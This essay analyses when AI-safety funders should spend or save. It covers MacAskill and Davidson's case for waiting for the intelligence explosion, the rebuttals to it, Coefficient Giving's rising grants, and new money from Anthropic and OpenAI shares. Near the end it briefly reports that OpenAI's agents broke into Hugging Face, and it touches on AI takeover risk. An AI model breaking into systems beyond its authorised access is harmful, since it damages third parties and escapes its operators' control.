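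Taylor and MacAskill call many of the numbers guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. A funder also has to multiply the leverage at each date by that date's probability. If 2027 is more than about one and a half times as likely as 2035, planning for 2027 is better by their figures, unless money can do less to reduce the risk by then. Lifland and colleagues have since made such odds easier to defend.

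### The dispute over saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill doesn't accept that AGI is a deadline for spending. He and his colleague Tom Davidson argue in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast, that funders should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion, when AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They think investments could grow 10- to 100-fold because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do.

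They also expect later money to be more useful. Charities struggle to grow because good staff are scarce. Once AI can fully replace human workers, a funder could buy as much skilled labour as it can afford. It could use AI researchers to develop defences against engineered diseases, or to study neglected subjects such as population ethics. Funders who adapt faster than large institutions might also find great bargains for a while.

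MacAskill worries that the whole argument may fail if giving well on a large scale depends on learning from experience one step at a time, which extra AI labour can't speed up. He and Davidson also discuss whether new donors will crowd out those who waited and whether a richer world will offer worse opportunities. Because a donor's values might also change, they suggest handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a constitution. MacAskill and Taylor return to the idea of handing over control in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can support existing projects without building new organisations.

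In a draft seen by Manifund, a charity that helps donors fund projects, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August, argues for 30% to 50%. In the single-funder formula with η at 1, these figures correspond to about 1.5% a year for MacAskill and 10% to 20% for Manifund, so a constant 10% hazard rate gives the bottom of Manifund's range.

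### Higher returns and other donors

A higher return favours waiting only if η is below 1. It makes each saved dollar grow faster, but it also makes the funder richer later, when an extra dollar will do less good. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, so the best spending rate is 10.2% whether the return is 5% or 50%. At η = 2, increasing the return from 5% to 50% increases the best spending rate from 7.6% to about 30%.

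For AI safety, η may well be below 1. Cook's guess about diminishing returns to research corresponds to an η of 0.7. At that value, a funder following the formula would spend almost nothing while returns stay above 34% a year, a rate that multiplies a fund tenfold in about seven years. But in Cook and Corlouer's full model, faster growth of capital raised the best spending rate, probably because the S-shaped curve adds further diminishing returns.

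Manifund's main objection is that other donors will be richer too. Many future donors hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that they can't yet sell. In Manifund's example, a donor could provide half of all funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits until that billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will also have grown tenfold, and those donors will be giving $1 trillion a year.

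If the good done rises with the logarithm of total spending (η = 1), a gift now that doubles total spending adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving $10 billion later, on top of $1 trillion, adds only ln 1.01, or about 0.01. The later period would have to matter about 70 times more for waiting to do more good. A hundredfold return wouldn't help, since everyone else's shares would rise as well. With η at 0.7, the later period would have to matter only about ten times more.

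Cheaper AI labour doesn't justify waiting at η = 1 either, because the other donors' trillion dollars would also buy more. At η = 0.7 it could, but only if each later dollar bought about 2,000 times as much work. MacAskill therefore needs to show that the intelligence explosion is a far more important time to spend, and that his funders will pay for things the other donors won't.

Manifund's figures are uncertain. If only a tenth of the trillion goes to the same cause, the later period has to matter about seven times more for waiting to match giving now, still with η at 1. If the new donors never appear and others go on giving $1 billion a year, waiting does about three and a half times as much good as giving now, even if both periods matter equally. Trammell's patient funder saves because other donors leave too little for later years. If much more money is coming, the years before it arrives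 are short of funds, and the same reasoning favours spending now.

Manifund also argues that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors need practice. MacAskill has a similar worry, and agrees that the best use of money now is often whatever will let a donor give more, and more effectively, when the explosion comes. Manifund replies that most good grants do this anyway. Part of the gap between 5% and 50% therefore comes from disagreement about how many good opportunities exist today. MacAskill thinks they could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund points out that the 2026 US election alone will cost $20 billion, and that who governs during the explosion could matter a great deal.

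MacAskill suggests that an aligned AI, one that reliably acts on human intentions, could eventually run a donor's foundation. Manifund objects that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This is a serious difficulty for safety funders in particular, because the plan relies on trustworthy AI before anyone has finished making AI trustworthy.

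### If humanity survives

In *AI #181*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the saved money is ready, humanity will either have lost or be winning, and if it is winning, money will be plentiful and the best opportunities will be gone. He adds that investing in AI companies may speed up the danger, though he accepts that funders can hedge. His argument is strongest if the explosion is very fast. If it lasts for years and the outcome stays open, money could still help during that time, which is the period MacAskill is saving for.

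Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on a forum, thought the two men disagree mainly about what happens if humanity survives. MacAskill believes some of those futures are vastly better than others, so improving them could matter more than preventing extinction. He estimates for Forethought that a future without AI takeover has only about a 7% chance of being close to the best possible, even with AGI in 2035. If the risk of takeover were 20%, eliminating it would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, while making a near-best future certain would multiply it by about fifteen.

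That comparison shows how much there is to gain, but not how much of that gain money can buy, or when. MacAskill lists extreme concentration of power as one of the main ways to lose a good future, and it could happen early in an intelligence explosion or before one. Other work has to start early because it takes years. Denkenberger, another commenter on the forum, gave as examples growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work should be well advanced before AGI arrives, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around then.

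## What funders of AI safety have done

The largest funder of AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no staff of its own and takes advice from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation's advisers were deciding how much to save years before anyone modelled the best rate of spending on AI safety.

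### A budget and a "last dollar"

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained its early policy in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. He budgeted 5% of available capital a year and expected to raise that share eventually. He kept it low at first because his staff still had much to learn about making grants. In 2016 they expected to finish work on grants worth over $100 million, up from less than $20 million the year before but still well below the budget.

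Karnofsky judged each grant by comparing it with the "last dollar" that Good Ventures would give. Money it doesn't grant today adds to what it can give at the end, so a grant is worth making only if it does more good per dollar than the last dollar would. In 2015 he had assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as cash given to very poor people, because cash transfers can absorb billions of dollars at any time. By GiveWell's estimates, its other top charities did three to seven times as much good as cash. By that test, Good Ventures should have given them as much as the budget allowed.

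A year later, Karnofsky thought the last dollar was probably worth more than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. He imagined four ways a much better use for billions of dollars might turn up, including an urgent need to reduce the risks of AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to those charities, there would be a 34% chance that at least one came true. That possibility alone would make the last dollar worth about 1.7 times as much as a gift to the charities today. He called his view a "very tentative, unstable guess" and still recommended giving the charities $50 million, partly because sudden changes make it hard for charities and other donors to plan.

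Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, but he had found few good grants to make in the field. He wanted to save because he expected to find better uses for the money later, whereas Trammell wanted to save for the investment returns.

Moskovitz and Tuna also want to give their money away within their lifetimes, which rules out the waits of a century or more in some of Trammell's examples. This aim doesn't by itself require fast spending. A fund that earns 5% and gives away equal amounts for 40 years pays out 5.8% of its starting value each year, barely more than Karnofsky's budget. Over ten years, it would pay out 13% a year. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending needed to meet the couple's aim.

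Tuna regrets some of the waiting. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she said that in 2019 her advisers identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund but were slow to act, partly because they chose to wait for more data. Lead permanently damages children's brains, and she said of the delay, "those are years we can't get back".

### From $168 million to $1 billion

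Giving to AI safety has risen steeply since 2022, when Cook and Corlouer found that funders were spending too slowly. Coefficient Giving published the following totals in September 2026 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
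| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments will pay for several years of work, so grantees won't spend the whole billion in 2026. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. The totals also don't show Good Ventures' spending rate, since its capital may have grown too.

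The scale of the increase was hard to foresee even inside Coefficient Giving. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because staff might put their time into creating organisations that could grow later.

One reason Coefficient Giving gives for its hurry is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience of using the technology, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer. Berger has also moved toward this view. He wrote in March that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and each time it hadn't.

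The other reason is that many new donors may soon enter the field. Organisations need calendar time to hire, expand and make plans, so Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A grant invested at a 5% annual return would grow by about 10% by then, so the argument works if a two-year head start is worth more than that growth.

The history of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that early grants can achieve more than later ones. Open Philanthropy first funded MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 when it was a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A much larger grant in 2025 could hardly have produced as many experienced researchers by now. But Berger chose MATS as an example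 because it succeeded, so being early probably made less difference for the average grant.

New donors also change the result of Karnofsky's last-dollar test. In 2016 the chance of finding better opportunities raised the value of the last dollar, which favoured saving. If other donors are about to give billions of dollars to the same causes, the last dollar will do less good, which favours spending now. Manifund reaches the same conclusion.

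### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's main limit is staff time. In May 2026 it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When it hired one fewer person, it said, the money that person would have directed usually sat in an account for another year. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. AI companies compete for the same candidates and can pay them millions of dollars a year.

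Coefficient Giving has tried to get more done with its existing staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety only 12 days after first talking to the institute's founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. It also makes larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Larger grants move more money per hour of work, but Berger thinks that helping to found new organisations can do more good in the long run, even though it takes far more work per dollar at first.

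Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important. Critics have asked why a funder with money to spare doesn't give another $10 million each to several established groups. Its staff reply that the extra money might do some good but less than other grants would. Some groups also want to depend less on a single funder, and others are waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do.

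A low spending rate can reflect a limited capacity to make grants rather than a choice to be patient. Good Ventures was below its budget in 2016 while its advisers were still learning to make grants, and in 2026 it wants to give faster than they can manage. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this limit, so a funder may need to start hiring a year or two before it can follow the model's spending schedule.

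### A fund designed to wait

Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to donate part of their profits, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 with $1 million from founding donors. The fund's managers invest the money until they find an exceptional opportunity to protect the long-term future, which Founders Pledge says may take years, decades or centuries. Founders Pledge's other funds often pay out donations within the year.

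*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes the fund's safeguards. A special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity holds the money, and a committee of specialists in the timing of giving manages it. Founders Pledge plans to turn the fund into a separate charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. At a 5% return, the original $1 million would grow to about $1.6 million by 2031, so reaching even $10 million depends mostly on new donations. That $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

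While they wait, the managers give away less than 1% of the fund each year to gain experience and build a track record. The most recent grant, announced with the fund's 2025 impact report, went to METR. The grant is a sensible choice for a patient fund because better measurements of AI progress could help its managers recognise when to spend.

Founders Pledge presents 2025 as a quiet year, but Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety that year. In the single-funder formula with η at 1, a spending rate below 1% is right only if δ and the hazard rate add up to less than 1% a year. Such a low total is hard to reconcile with recent forecasts of AGI, unless the managers expect their money to be about as useful after AGI arrives. They might, because the fund can respond to any threat to the long-term future, not only those from AI.

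Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, no longer recommends the fund. According to its *Founders Pledge* page, Giving What We Can now recommends only charities and funds backed by evaluators it has investigated and chosen to rely on. The change wasn't a judgment on patient philanthropy, and people can still donate to the fund through its website.

### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

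Most of the new donors Coefficient Giving expects are people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, roughly estimated their giving in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She counted $370 billion of charitable assets and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year, or $37 billion. The table also shows the estimate at two lower spending rates.

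| Source | Assets | Giving at 1.5% a year | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $3.3 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $0.9 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $5.6 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |

Ransohoff thought 10% was conservative, since foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, was more doubtful. He said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July discussion with Berger, that the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year even in earlier waves of new wealth. Reich's rate may be too low for this group, because Ransohoff counted only money already pledged or set aside for charity.

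The value of those assets has changed since May. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, compared with the $900 billion in Ransohoff's estimate. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and that the promised shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. This implies that the founders own about 9% of the company, less than the 13% Ransohoff assumed. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at $130 billion, compared with Ransohoff's $220 billion. The lower figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, while Ransohoff used $850 billion.

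Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, at three to one for some early staff. In October it promised another 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Together with the founders' and employees' pledges, this would dedicate about 20% of the company to the public good, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). But the fund may spend little on AI safety. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and says it does its safety research in-house.

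Donations from Anthropic employees will also take time to arrive, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may then put the shares in donor-advised funds, where donors get an immediate tax deduction but face no deadline for passing the money on. Reich calls these funds "a scandal". Berger is less worried because he believes they pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich points out that individual accounts can still pay out nothing for decades.

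Reich urged the OpenAI Foundation to hire more staff if it wants to give away $100 billion quickly. The foundation had pledged to give $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 1% of its stake at either valuation. It is legally a public charity, so the 5% minimum for private foundations doesn't apply, although Berger suspects it will eventually become one. The rule would then require it to pay out about $6.5 billion a year if its stake were worth $130 billion.

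### Giving before the money arrives

Berger advises donors who already have cash to spend it faster, because there may be fewer urgent gaps to fill once the new money comes. Suppose AI safety receives $1 billion this year and, next year, the same amount plus 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, for a total of $2.85 billion. If η is 1 and the two years are otherwise equally important, a dollar given this year does about 2.7 times as much good as one invested at 5% and given next year. If only a tenth of the extra $1.85 billion arrives by then, giving now is still about 13% better.

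This reasoning suits small donors particularly well, but they probably add little by giving to Coefficient Giving, which already has more money than its staff can direct. They may do more by giving to an organisation it hasn't had time to review, or one that wants to rely on it less. However, small donors usually know less about these organisations, and some of the projects Coefficient Giving turned down will have been weak.

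### When AI share prices fall

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked outside groups to analyse the incident, including Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says that such expertise wouldn't exist without philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

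Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, Pollard reports. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give depends on their price.

The value of Anthropic's new fund would respond even more strongly to a rise in the company's value. The fund's board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7%, and its value would rise by 110%. If the share price then halved, the fund's value would also halve.

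AI safety lost a major source of money this way when FTX collapsed, which Ransohoff mentions as a warning. The harm from another fall would depend on its cause. If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, AGI would probably be further away and safety researchers would have more time. If they fell because borrowing became expensive or competition cut profits, the technology might keep advancing while money for safety work ran short. Organisations that had expanded because they expected new grants might have to lay off people who took years to train.

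Funders can reduce this risk by selling some of their AI shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. They would then miss part of any further rise in the share price, which could be a significant loss if AI shares rise most when AGI is close and safety work is most urgent. But keeping the shares creates a conflict of interest, because a funder whose budget grows with an AI company's value has a reason to be lenient with that company.
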